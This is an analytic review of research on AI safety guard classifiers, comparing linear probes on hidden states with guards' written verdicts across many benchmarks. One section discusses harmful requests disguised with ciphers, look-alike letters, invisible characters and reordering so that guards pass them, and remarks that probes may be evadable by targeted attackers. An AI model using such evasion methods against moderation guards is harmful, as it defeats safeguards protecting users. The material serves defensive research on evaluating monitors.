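That result deserves more attention than the headline comparison. The guard beat those probes even though they were trained on the same splits as SIREN and so had the same advantage in labels. A linear boundary in one layer of the general model therefore separated harmful from harmless text less well than the fine-tuned guard's verdict did.

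But the probes may have been weaker than necessary because they used mean pooling. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their own classifier on four backbones, using the last token's state scored 1.7 to 3.3 points higher than mean pooling. A gain of that size would close most of the gap between the probes and the guard.

The remaining 8 points between the best layer probe and SIREN come from combining layers and from the MLP. Weighting the layers by their probe scores, rather than equally, accounts for about 1.3 points on the two smallest backbones. Jiao and colleagues did not test a linear classifier on the combined vector, so it's unclear how much of the rest comes from each source. The split matters for the question of underuse because a gain mostly from combining layers would mean that the label is linearly readable but spread across the backbone's layers. If the gain comes mostly from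 the MLP, then the MLP, not the backbone, does part of the processing that distinguishes harmful text.

### Evidence that SIREN learned more than the benchmarks

Jiao and colleagues offer three results against the view that SIREN merely fits its test sets. One is that SIREN's precision and recall are close to each other on every benchmark, while the guards' are often far apart. Recall also varies between benchmarks for Qwen3Guard 0.6B, which catches 95% of the harmful items in SafeRLHF but 63% in Aegis. The researchers suggest that pretraining gives a general model a consistent notion of harm, which safety fine-tuning can distort.

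I don't think the data favour that reading over a simpler one.

A classifier trained on a benchmark's labels will tend to balance precision and recall on that benchmark, because it learns from those labels where the benchmark's boundary between safe and unsafe content lies. This training would produce the same balance regardless of what the model learned in pretraining.

The other two results use Think, a benchmark of reasoning traces from Qwen that SIREN was not trained on. SIREN beat the guards there, by an average of 11.2 points of F1 for the 8B models. The format was new to SIREN, but the prompts behind the traces come from the BeaverTails test set, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and SIREN was trained on BeaverTails. Think is still the best evidence that SIREN's advantage extends beyond matched splits.

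SIREN also flagged more of the unsafe traces than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of Qwen3Guard for text that a model is still generating. That comparison measured only recall on unsafe traces, so a classifier that flagged safe and unsafe traces alike more often would also do well on it. Without a count of false alarms on safe traces, the result is weak evidence that SIREN is the better detector.

### A shared training set

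The classifier in the experiment with three training sets is the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM). Its comparison with WildGuard comes much closer to holding the training data fixed, because MLPM's standard training set is WildGuardMix.

MLPM represents each class by a prototype, the average hidden state of its training prompts at their last token. A new prompt gets the label of the nearer prototype. The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the hidden states vary in each direction:

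d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the prototype and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose the two prototypes differ by 2 in an entry with a standard deviation of 4, and by 1 in an uncorrelated entry with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ordinary distance gives the first entry more weight. Mahalanobis distance divides each difference by its standard deviation, giving 0.5 and 2, so the second entry has more weight.

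Both classes share one Σ, which makes the method simpler than it looks. When we subtract the two squared distances, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel:

d(h, μ_safe)² − d(h, μ_harm)² = 2(μ_harm − μ_safe)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

The result is a linear probe with direction Σ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe). MLPM has one such probe per layer. It converts each probe's output to a probability, learns layer weights under an L1 penalty that sets many of them to zero, and sums the weighted probabilities from the remaining layers. It has no MLP, so it is much closer than SIREN to the linear probes that define Δ.

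Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared MLPM with five guards on eight sets of prompts. The table shows the two comparisons in which MLPM and the guard use similar backbones.

| Classifier | Backbone | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MLPM | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 87.55 |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B, pretrained | 88.93 |
| MLPM | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 88.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama 8B | 79.56 |

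When both were trained on the same data, WildGuard had a higher F1 than Mistral with MLPM on six of the eight benchmarks, tied on one, and lost only on XSTest, which contains many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On seven sets of harmless prompts, such as school mathematics and coding questions, MLPM passed 98.9% and WildGuard 98.7%, so neither gained its F1 by flagging more ordinary text. Both take their cutoff from WildGuardMix rather than fitting a threshold to each benchmark.

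The two are still not perfectly matched, because WildGuard is a fine-tuned version of the pretrained Mistral-7B-v0.3, while MLPM uses the hidden states of an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B whose version the paper does not give. That difference matters, since MLPM's average was about ten points lower with a pretrained Mistral 7B. WildGuard also learned to detect refusals and harmful responses from the same examples, which could have helped or hurt its verdicts on prompts.

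The 1.4-point difference is small compared with the effect of changing the backbone. The same method averaged 85.95 on Qwen3 8B and 90.18 on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper emphasises that the OLMo version beats WildGuard, but the comparison doesn't include an OLMo model fine-tuned to write a label. The result is therefore better evidence about OLMo as a backbone than about the effect of generating verdicts.

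MLPM's performance also depends on using several layers. Using only Mistral's last layer lowered its average from 87.55 to 84.18, almost 5 points below WildGuard. Replacing Mahalanobis distance with ordinary distance on that layer lowered the average further, to 77.39. Logistic regression, a standard probe, gave 84.32 on the same layer, so Mahalanobis distance outperformed only the cruder probe based on ordinary distance.

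### The lead over Llama Guard 3

On Llama, MLPM beats Llama Guard 3 by 8.7 points. The training data differ again, and WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests from a team that overlaps with WildGuard's, accounts for a disproportionate share of the difference, nearly two fifths. MLPM scored 94.7 on it and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.8. The test portion has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, so a filter that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 95.0. A high F1 on this set shows that a classifier catches disguised requests, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the classifier can tell them from harmless ones.

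Two other benchmarks in the average, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, have no harmless prompts. Both classifiers score about 99 on them, which narrows the gap between their averages.

Without WildJailbreak, MLPM's lead is about 6 points, and some of it looks real. On XSTest, where most prompts are harmless, MLPM scored 97.4 and Llama Guard 3 scored 88.5. On OpenAI's moderation set, Llama Guard 3 scored higher, with 79.1 to MLPM's 72.9.

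MLPM needs few training examples to perform this well. With 100 prompts from WildGuardMix, the Llama version scored 82.7, and with 1,000 it scored 86.2. These are scores on WildGuardMix according to the paper's text, but averages over all the benchmarks according to its table caption. Llama Guard 3 scored below 82.7 on both measures, at 76.8 and 79.6 respectively. A hundred prompts are too few to teach a classifier what harm is, so the instruction-tuned Llama model must already separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well. These results don't show whether Llama Guard 3 also does so internally, because MLPM did not use Llama Guard 3's hidden states.

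### A trained head in place of a written label

Some developers keep the fine-tuned guard but replace its written label with a classification head, a small trained layer that turns a hidden state directly into class probabilities. If having to write the label as a word seriously limited the guard's accuracy, a head should do clearly better.

Astroware AI's HaloGuard has one version of each kind. HaloGuard 1.0 judges prompts by writing a label, while HaloGuard 2.0 judges responses with a linear head (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, *HaloGuard 2.0*, 2026). The 0.8B versions average 90.9 and 83.6 respectively, but on different tasks and benchmarks, so these scores can't show which kind is better. The developers chose a head for HaloGuard 2.0 because the guard scores a response at every token, and writing a label each time would multiply the computation.

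HaloGuard 2.0 is more useful as evidence about training data. After its first round of training, its average F1 was 72.8, and it had largely learned to judge the prompt instead of the response. Given pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. Lenin and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy on 106,043 new responses and averaged its weights with those of the original, which raised F1 to 83.6. The architecture and the linear head stayed the same, so the gain of nearly 11 points came from changes in data and training. No comparison of classifier heads with generated labels that holds other things roughly constant shows nearly as large an effect on ordinary benchmarks.

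The developers drew on errors from the six test benchmarks when designing the new responses, which is another, milder case of fitting the data to the test. They also checked 3,107 errors by an intermediate model against their own policy and attributed about a third to wrong labels or differences in policy. A better readout would not remove these apparent errors, although a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels might learn to reproduce those labels.

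### Qwen3Guard with and without the written label

Qwen3Guard allows a much closer comparison because its two guards come in the same three sizes from the same model family. Qwen3Guard-Gen generates its label as text. Qwen3Guard-Stream passes the last layer's hidden state through a learned matrix, a normalisation and a second matrix to get the probabilities of "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". It has separate heads for prompts and responses.

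The comparison is fairest on prompts, because the streaming guard judges a prompt only at its final token, when it has the whole text. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* averages scores over seven English benchmarks, using the better mode for each benchmark. Its individual scores can also be averaged with the mode held fixed.

| Size | Mode | Written label | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | strict | 84.7 | 84.7 |
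| 0.6B | loose | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| 0.6B | best per benchmark | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| 4B | strict | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| 4B | loose | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| 4B | best per benchmark | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| 8B | strict | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| 8B | loose | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| 8B | best per benchmark | 90.0 | 88.3 |

With a fixed mode, the two guards score within a point of each other at every size. The head does equally well or slightly better in strict mode and slightly worse in loose mode. Choosing the mode per benchmark helps the written label more because its two modes differ more, but an operator with mixed traffic cannot make that choice.

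The head scores lower than the written label in other settings. On prompts in about 40 languages, the 0.6B streaming guard averaged 64.4, compared with 74.8 for the written label, but the difference was 1.4 points at 4B and 2.3 at 8B. On English responses, the head was 2 to 3 points behind at every size.

The result on responses reflects differences in timing as well as readout. Qwen3Guard-Gen processes the complete response before giving a verdict. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response as soon as it classifies two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial, and cannot withdraw the flag if the next sentence makes the meaning clear. Its training labels also differ. To find where a response becomes unsafe, Qwen's team sampled many continuations from each point and had Qwen3Guard-Gen label them. They marked a token as unsafe if Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged at least 85% of the continuations and a larger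 model agreed. Qwen3Guard-Stream therefore learned partly from Qwen3Guard-Gen's written verdicts, which makes it less likely to correct that guard's mistakes.

### A head on an existing guard

*UniGuard* comes closer still because it starts from a finished guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B. It adds a head that reads the last layer's states at all token positions, averages them using learned attention weights, and applies a linear classifier. The researchers then fine-tuned the guard on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten in several formats, such as a single prompt, a long conversation, or a log of an AI agent using tools.

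On eight standard tests of prompts and responses, the new version scored an average of 0.35 F1 points lower than the original, and the largest change on any test was about one point. If the last layer had held much easily readable information that the written label failed to convey, the new version should have shown some improvement. This comparison is limited by the small training set and by the head reading only the last layer. The head could find a better direction within that layer, but it could not use an earlier layer that might have worked better.

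On unfamiliar formats, however, F1 rose from 9.8 to 66.4 on ATBench, which consists of long agent logs, and from 4.3 to 64.8 on PolicyGuardBench, where the task is to judge whether an agent broke a stated policy. The researchers changed the training data and the training objective along with the readout, so these gains are not clear evidence that the original guard already contained the needed information. One added objective trains the model to produce similar hidden states for the same case in different formats. When the researchers left out both this objective and the calibration term, F1 on ATBench fell to 46.7.

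A plot of the original guard's hidden states is also evidence against the idea that they contained unused safety information. Safe and unsafe examples formed fairly distinct groups for prompts and responses but were mixed together for agent logs. The plot reduces about a thousand dimensions to two, so a direction that separates safe logs from unsafe ones could exist without being visible. Still, the plot suggests that the guard had not organised agent logs by safety before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning added this structure rather than reading out what was already there.

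### Probes and label-writers trained on the same data

In Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with biological weapons without running a second large model. They trained every classifier on the same 70,000 or so synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, which is the strictest control of training data among these studies. The test set included prompts disguised in new ways and about 2,500 successful attacks by human testers on an earlier system.

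Their linear probes read the chat model itself, from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, and differ in how they combine tokens. A mean probe uses mean pooling. A moving-average probe avoids diluting short harmful passages by scoring every token and smoothing the scores:

m_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · m_(t−1)

Here s_t is the probe's score for token t, and the prompt's score is the highest m_t. A single odd token has limited effect on this score, but a run of suspicious tokens raises it wherever the run occurs. A suffix probe adds a question about biological harm to the end of the prompt and reads the state at the last token, much as a guard does to compute its verdict score.

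The competitors all generate "harmful" or "not". Some are smaller models from the same family, fully retrained as classifiers. Others reuse the chat model and retrain only its last layer or layers. The study measures how many harmful prompts each one catches when it is allowed to flag between 0.1% and 10% of harmless prompts. It gives most weight to the low end of that range because false alarms cause problems in practice. The result doesn't depend on a single threshold.

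| Classifier | Extra computation | Output | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model, fully retrained | 100% | written label | best |
| Chat model, last layer retrained | about 4% | written label | similar to the 25% model |
| Suffix probe | about 3% | linear probe | between the 2% and 9% models |
| Moving-average probe | about 0.1% | linear probe | between the 2% and 9% models |
| Mean probe | about 0.1% | linear probe | below the 0.6% model |

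(The percentages are relative to the chat model, and the "25% model" is a smaller classifier with a quarter of its cost. Anthropic keeps the true architecture confidential, so the figures for the probes and the retrained layer are illustrative.)

With equal training data, generative guards based on the large model outperformed linear probes on the same model. The probes performed impressively for how little compute they use, which is what the study aimed to show. But their results don't suggest that generating a label limits a classifier's performance.

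The row for retraining only the last layer is the most informative. All the earlier layers stay as they were in the chat model, yet the result is close to that of full retraining, and retraining up to 16 layers brought no clear improvement. So the chat model's hidden states already contain most of the information the best classifier uses, in a form that one more layer can extract. A linear probe extracts less of it. Unlike a probe, a transformer layer can combine information from several tokens nonlinearly. Having the model generate its answer as a word does little harm if the last layer has been trained to prepare that answer.

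Cunningham and colleagues also tried two-stage systems, in which a low-compute classifier passes suspicious prompts to the fully retrained large model. Some of these did slightly better than the large model alone. The researchers attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so that the first stage filters out harmless prompts that the second would have flagged. Simply subtracting one stage's score from the other's would miss this contribution from the weaker classifier. The two stages had different weights, however, so the extra information need not have been present in the large model.

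All of these tests used fixed attacks. The human testers had no access to the probes and did not try to fool them. A probe could be easier to evade once attackers target it.

### From a backbone's hidden states to a guard's

Most of these classifiers read a general model, while the question of underuse concerns the guard. Write P for the score of a classifier trained on the hidden states of a given model, and V for the score of the guard's verdicts. A comparison such as SIREN's then splits into two parts:

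P(backbone) − V(guard) = [P(backbone) − P(guard)] + [P(guard) − V(guard)]

The first bracket, P(backbone) − P(guard), measures how fine-tuning changes what a classifier can read from the hidden states, and it can be positive or negative. The second, P(guard) − V(guard), is the internal–output gap. Suppose P(backbone) is 87 and V(guard) is 83. If fine-tuning blurred some distinctions and P(guard) is also 83, the guard uses everything the classifier can find, and the 4-point loss occurred during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning sharpened them and P(guard) is 90, the internal–output gap is 7 points, not the 4 points between P(backbone) and V(guard).

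If SIREN on the backbone outscores the guard, then a model of that size and pretraining can support a better classifier for those labels, and the guard's developers could in principle have done better on that benchmark. That result does not show where the gap arose. Jiao and colleagues also ran SIREN on two of the guards, where it scored slightly higher than on the backbones, but it was trained on the same splits and so had the same advantage in labels. Removing that advantage would require fine-tuning a generative guard on those seven splits and comparing its verdicts with SIREN's.

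The comparisons that the guards win are also inconclusive. WildGuard's verdicts beat MLPM, a classifier on Mistral's hidden states, but MLPM was not applied to WildGuard's own hidden states, which could support a classifier that beats both.

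## Reading a guard's own activations beside its verdict

Measuring the internal–output gap, P(guard) − V(guard), requires a same-weights comparison, which very few researchers have run on a guard. Zhang and colleagues ran the most heavily controlled study, on Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B, and most of what they first found was an artefact of the probe.

Zhang and colleagues studied harmful requests disguised so that a guard passes them but a chat model may still understand them. The usual evaluation records only the share of these requests that get through, so the researchers examined the guards' activations to distinguish requests whose harm the guard missed from those whose harm it detected internally but passed anyway.

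### Possible outcomes for a disguised request

For each harmful prompt, a single forward pass shows whether a linear probe detects harmful content in the guard's hidden states and whether the guard blocks the prompt.

| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harmful content | blocked on content | decoded but not blocked |
| Probe detects nothing | blocked without decoding | never decoded |

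Prompts in the "decoded but not blocked" category would suggest underuse. Many prompts in "blocked without decoding" would suggest that the guard reacts to strange-looking text regardless of its content. Zhang and colleagues argue that more training on verdicts can fix a guard that decodes a request but still allows it, but not one that never decodes the request. Their claim about the guard that never decodes the request seems too strong, because fine-tuning also changes the lower layers and could teach a guard to read an unfamiliar kind of text.

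If the probe fails the controls on one kind of alteration, the researchers classify every prompt altered that way as "unmeasured". They don't count those prompts as never decoded, because the content could be present in a form that a linear probe misses, or at a token they did not examine.

### A probe trained only on plain text

The prompts come from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, so a probe can't succeed by recognising topics. The researchers ran every prompt in plain text and in 19 altered versions. Twelve versions use ciphers or character codes, two reorder the text, and five change its surface, for example with look-alike letters or invisible characters. A short sentence before each altered request names the alteration.

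The team fitted logistic regression probes to each guard's activations on the plain-text prompts. They fitted a probe at 64 places in each guard, covering the input to each of 32 layers at both the end of the request and the end of the full prompt. They applied these probes to the altered prompts without refitting. A probe trained on plain text should transfer only if the altered prompts produce similar hidden states, whereas one trained on altered text could exploit any difference between the harmful and harmless sets, even if the guard had not recovered the meaning.

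For each alteration, Zhang and colleagues kept the highest AUROC among the 64 places. Choosing the best of 64 inflates the score, so their significance test repeats that choice on shuffled data. They shuffle the labels of the altered prompts, take the highest AUROC among the 64 places again, and do this 200 times. They call an alteration measurable if fewer than 5% of the shuffled scores reach the real one.

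AUROC describes a whole set of prompts, so the study needs another rule for single prompts. A harmful prompt counts as decoded if its probe score exceeds the scores of 75% of the harmless prompts with the same alteration.

### What each control removed

Each row of the table adds a stricter requirement. The figures are the number of alterations, out of 19, that remain.

| Requirement | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
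|---|---|---|
| Beats shuffled labels | 17 | 12 |
| Beats labels shuffled among prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Clears a floor set by undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Holds for requests the probe has not seen | 3 | 4 |
| Passes the wrapper control | 3 | 3 |

Taken at face value, the top row means that both guards represent the content of most ciphers. Zhang and colleagues checked this without a probe by asking the general models behind the guards to write out the original text. Llama 3.1 8B could not restore any request under 12 of the alterations, and Mistral 7B could not restore any under 14. If the guards have the same limits, Llama Guard could decode at most 7 alterations and WildGuard at most 5, so at least 10 of Llama Guard's 17 positive results and 7 of WildGuard's 12 are false.

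Prompt length explains most of these cases. Harmful requests average 86 characters and harmless ones 74, so length alone gives an AUROC of 0.65, and the alterations preserve this difference. The length-matched test therefore shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. For example, a group of long prompts with 12 harmful and 8 harmless labels still has 12 harmful labels after shuffling. A probe that responds only to length then scores as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, and fails the test. 6 and 7 alterations passed, of which the general models could not decode 1 and 3, respectively.

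**The floor** excludes results that are statistically significant but small. The researchers set it at the mean plus two standard deviations of the AUROCs for alterations that the general model could not decode at all. This removed the result they had built the study around, a cipher under which Llama Guard appeared to decode 77 of 100 harmful prompts and blocked none. It also removed three similar results for WildGuard, with rates of 76, 69 and 66. High decoding with no blocking can come from a faulty probe as well as from extreme underuse, because when a guard blocks nothing, every false detection by the probe counts as content that the guard decoded and passed.

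The multiplier of two is somewhat arbitrary. On one guard, it set the floor so low that an undecodable alteration would have exceeded it if the researchers had not already excluded such alterations by definition.

**The holdout** tests whether the probe memorised the requests. The altered prompts are the same 200 requests that the probe was trained on in plain text, few enough for it to memorise. After the earlier controls, the best AUROC was 0.985, for look-alike letters on Llama Guard. But a probe trained on some plain-text prompts and tested on others reached only 0.935 at the same place, and a probe should not do better on disguised text than on plain text.

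Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted the probe on half the requests and tested it on altered versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. They also scored each probe on altered versions of the requests it had been trained on, which showed that AUROC dropped almost entirely because the probe had not seen the original requests in training, not because the training set was smaller.

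Comparing results with the floor could not have revealed this problem. Memory raised AUROC by 0.15 to 0.24 on seven of the surface-alteration results, but by at most 0.05 on undecodable text, because a probe can recognise a request only if the guard recovers enough of it. The holdout removed one more alteration on Llama Guard, where its AUROC of 0.706 was just under the floor of 0.707. That difference means little by itself, but the AUROC was also lower than the discarded cipher's.

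**The wrapper control** checks whether a guard's verdict might be a response to the sentence that names the alteration, by putting the same sentence in front of plain text. In one case, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts with the sentence but only 25 of 100 altered harmful ones. Its verdicts in that case do not track harm well enough to support any conclusion about the 56 prompts it seemed to decode and pass.

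Finally, the researchers checked whether the remaining verdicts could depend on length alone. They compared the guard with the best rule that used only length and blocked as many prompts as the guard did. In all six remaining cases, the guard separated harmful from harmless prompts better than that rule, by 10 to 32 percentage points.

### The remaining cases

Three alterations remain for each guard. One changes only the word order, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a control. The table gives their counts per 100 harmful prompts, and the last column adds a comparison they do not make.

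| Guard | Alteration | Passed | Decoded but passed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | look-alike letters | 8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | invisible characters | 17 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | word order | 35 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | look-alike letters | 25 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| WildGuard | invisible characters | 29 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard | word order | 27 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

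The study's main positive finding is for invisible characters, at about 8 prompts per 100 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. The counts were 17 and 23 before the holdout. These two results stand out because their ranges across the random splits, 2 to 16 and 2 to 14, exclude zero.

But these counts should be compared with what chance would produce, not with zero. By design, the cutoff for "decoded" marks a quarter of harmless prompts as decoded. If the probe could not tell the 29 harmful prompts that WildGuard passed from harmless ones, it would still mark about 7 of them as decoded, which is the number the study found. For Llama Guard, the study found 8 where chance would give about 4, but 4 is well within the range across splits.

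For WildGuard, the pattern is closer to the opposite of underuse, because the probe and the verdict mostly missed the same prompts. Across the six cases, the probe marked 63 to 79% of all harmful prompts as decoded, but only about 23% of the harmful prompts with invisible characters that WildGuard let through. Zhang and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds, since a probe that cannot rely on remembered requests tends to miss some content.

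Neither guard blocks more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts in any cipher, but the study cannot show whether they decoded the ones they let through. It also finds that, in each of the six cases, the guard blocked at most 1 prompt per 100 without decoding it. That figure relies on a lenient cutoff and a probe trained on the same requests. With the stricter cutoff and unseen requests, it rises to between 7 and 26 per 100, so the guards may still react to how altered text looks.

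Zhang and colleagues did not edit the hidden states, so their study tests whether information can be decoded from those states, but not whether the guard uses that information or whether it causally influences the verdict. They propose ablating the probe's direction as the next experiment.

The study's plain-text baseline offers limited evidence about ordinary prompts. Llama Guard blocked about 98 of the 100 harmful requests and 23 of the harmless ones, while WildGuard blocked about 99 and 45. This left few harmful requests that either guard could have recognized internally but let through. Their errors were mostly false alarms on harmless requests about sensitive topics, and probes tested on unseen plain-text requests separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. Any underuse here would therefore appear as excessive blocking, and a higher cutoff for blocking might fix much of it.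 The study does not report the verdict score's AUROC on plain text, which is needed to compare the verdict with the probes.

### Verdict probabilities layer by layer

Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, also examined Llama Guard's hidden states while it judged altered text. They converted the hidden state after each layer into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", as the guard itself does after its last layer, without training a probe. In their plotted examples, the probability curves for an original prompt and its altered version match up to layer 27, then separate over the last five layers.

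The guard may have the right answer until layer 27 and then lose it, but the curves would also match if the verdict direction meant little in the earlier layers, for either version of the prompt. The alterations do affect the guard early on, since Lv and colleagues also show that altered prompts are already displaced in the embeddings, before the first layer. A probe trained on original prompts at layer 27 and applied to altered ones would help to decide between these readings.

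Their accuracy figures slightly exaggerate the contrast. Llama Guard 3 was certain to score 100% on the original prompts, because the researchers kept only those on which it, OpenAI's moderation service and human checkers agreed. It scores close to zero on most altered versions of XSTest and BeaverTails. Small trained modules raised average accuracy on altered XSTest prompts to about 92%, but they change the hidden states, so their success does not show that the original states contained the answer.

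### Ordinary prompts and responses

Same-weights comparisons on ordinary text are even rarer. Besides the SIREN results on two guards, the only others are one study of Qwen3Guard and one set of released probes. None of them gives an AUROC for both a linear probe and the verdict score of the same guard.

The study is by Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, and it reports a large gap. They read Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer vector in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. They scored every feature j on a set of labelled examples:

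s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's peak activation in unsafe and safe examples. A feature that averages 3 on unsafe text and 1 on safe text, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, gets a score of 1. NExT-Guard keeps about 32 of the highest-scoring features, adds up their activations at each token, weighted by s_j, and flags the text when the sum exceeds a threshold. The method uses labels to choose and weight the features, so it resembles a simple probe, though Fang and colleagues call it training-free. The table compares NExT-Guard's F1 with that of the guard's verdicts.

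| Benchmark | Verdict | NExT-Guard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, prompts | 75.0 | 88.9 | 13.9 |
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 81.3 | 84.0 | 2.7 |
| SimpleSafetyTests, prompts | 96.9 | 99.5 | 2.6 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 63.2 | 88.8 | 25.6 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 84.8 | 81.2 | −3.6 |
| Aegis 2.0, responses | 85.1 | 82.9 | −2.2 |

NExT-Guard beats the guard's own verdict by an average of 6.4 points on prompts and 6.6 on responses. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that guards detect more risk internally than their verdicts show. But nearly all of the lead comes from Aegis and SafeRLHF, and the Aegis result looks like a threshold effect. The verdict scores 75.0 on Aegis, close to the guard's loose-mode score in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The guard's strict-mode score in that report is 91.4, which is higher than NExT-Guard's.

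The SafeRLHF result is harder to dismiss, because NExT-Guard scores nearly 89 and no other guard in the study scores above 64. But a guard can have a low F1 on this benchmark and still rank examples well, as ShieldGemma did, so the cutoff may again account for much of the gap. Without a threshold-free score, the 25.6 points can't be divided between the cutoff and hidden information.

A simple way to remove the threshold from the comparison is to set a probe's cutoff so that it flags exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) did this in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, which compared probes on 15 chat models with the models' own refusals. Probes applied just before the reply began caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Part of that gap came from refusals in unusual words, which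 the automatic count had missed. The researchers also trained text-only classifiers on the same examples. In every model, one based on word frequencies ranked harmful prompts better than Latent Guard, an earlier monitor that reads hidden states at the end of the request. Both the matched cutoff and the text-only baseline would be easy to apply to Qwen3Guard.

*LLM Guardrails Probing*, a collection on Hugging Face, contains logistic regression probes for two guards, Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B. It reports scores only for probes on general models, so it doesn't show how either guard's probe compares with the guard's own verdict. The general-model probes reach an F1 of 84 to 86 on English prompts from Aegis 2.0. A probe's cutoff can also fail. For the Gemma 2 2B probe, AUPRC fell only from 93.2 on English prompts to 88.6 on Russian ones, while macro F1 fell from 80.6 to 46.0.

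For the two guards, the collection also includes probes that sort prompts into correct blocks, correct passes, false alarms and misses. If such a probe distinguished misses from correct passes better than the verdict score does, that would be good evidence that the hidden states contain information the verdict lacks.

### Agent logs

The widest gap between a guard's hidden states and its verdict comes from logs of AI agents using tools. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) uses 180 pairs of logs from TraceSafe, a benchmark for guards. The logs in each pair have identical messages and end in the same tool call. They differ only in that tool's documentation, which is less complete in the log labelled unsafe. In one pair, an agent enters a user's password into a login tool, and the documentation in the unsafe log omits the explanation of which field is for the password.

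The researchers measured how often the unsafe log in a pair got the higher score, which requires no cutoff and would be 50% by chance. The verdict scores of Qwen3Guard 4B, Llama Guard 3 8B and AgentDoG 4B, a guard made for agent logs, were at or below chance. A direction computed from the guards' hidden states correctly ordered up to 94% of held-out pairs. This signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakened towards the end. In the last layer, the verdict direction was about as unrelated to the computed direction as a random one would be.

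So the cutoff cannot explain the gap, but a difference in policy might. Hidden states can encode that a tool has poor documentation even if the guard's policy doesn't treat that as unsafe. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are content filters, and a verdict that ignores tool documentation may be correct under their rules. Jiao and Anderson also made the same edit to a tool that the agent never calls, and the direction they had found in the general model Qwen3 4B then ordered only 54% of pairs correctly. This suggests that the direction depends on which tool the agent uses, but it could still mark incomplete documentation rather than danger.

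The contrast is much smaller for the kind of harm that guards are trained to catch. In 258 other pairs, an agent responds harmfully in one log and safely in the other. The guards' verdict scores ordered more than 70% of these pairs correctly, and the best direction in Qwen3 4B ordered 73%.

Cutoffs strongly affect guards' scores on complete agent benchmarks. On TraceSafe as a whole, Qwen3Guard 4B had perfect precision but caught fewer than 1% of unsafe logs. Jiao and Anderson set a new cutoff for each guard on each of six benchmarks. This raised average macro F1 from 38.4 to 54.4 for Qwen3Guard, from 52.2 to 60.9 for Llama Guard, and from 62.3 to 65.5 for AgentDoG.

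### The same labels for the verdict and the probe

Jiao and Anderson also fine-tuned Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to write "safe" or "unsafe" after an agent log, then trained probes on the hidden states of the resulting guards, using the same training logs and labels. This comparison is the most relevant to underuse because it removes the policy mismatch and the advantage in training data that affect nearly every other comparison. The table shows average macro F1 on unseen logs from the six benchmarks.

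| Backbone | Probe on the backbone | Guard's verdict | Probe on the guard | Combined classifiers on the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 80.7 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

For a linear probe, the internal–output gap is 0.1 points on Qwen and −0.4 on Llama, and neither differs meaningfully from zero. All the values needed to split P(backbone) − V(guard) are available here. For Qwen the two parts are

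80.7 − 84.2 = (80.7 − 84.3) + (84.3 − 84.2)

or −3.5 = −3.6 + 0.1. Fine-tuning made the labels easier to read from the hidden states, and the written verdict kept up with the improvement.

The new guards also learned the distinctions the released ones miss. On TraceSafe, the new guards' verdicts scored 89.6 and 95.0, compared with 34.7 for Qwen3Guard and 48.6 for Llama Guard. A written label can therefore convey this kind of risk when the training data include it.

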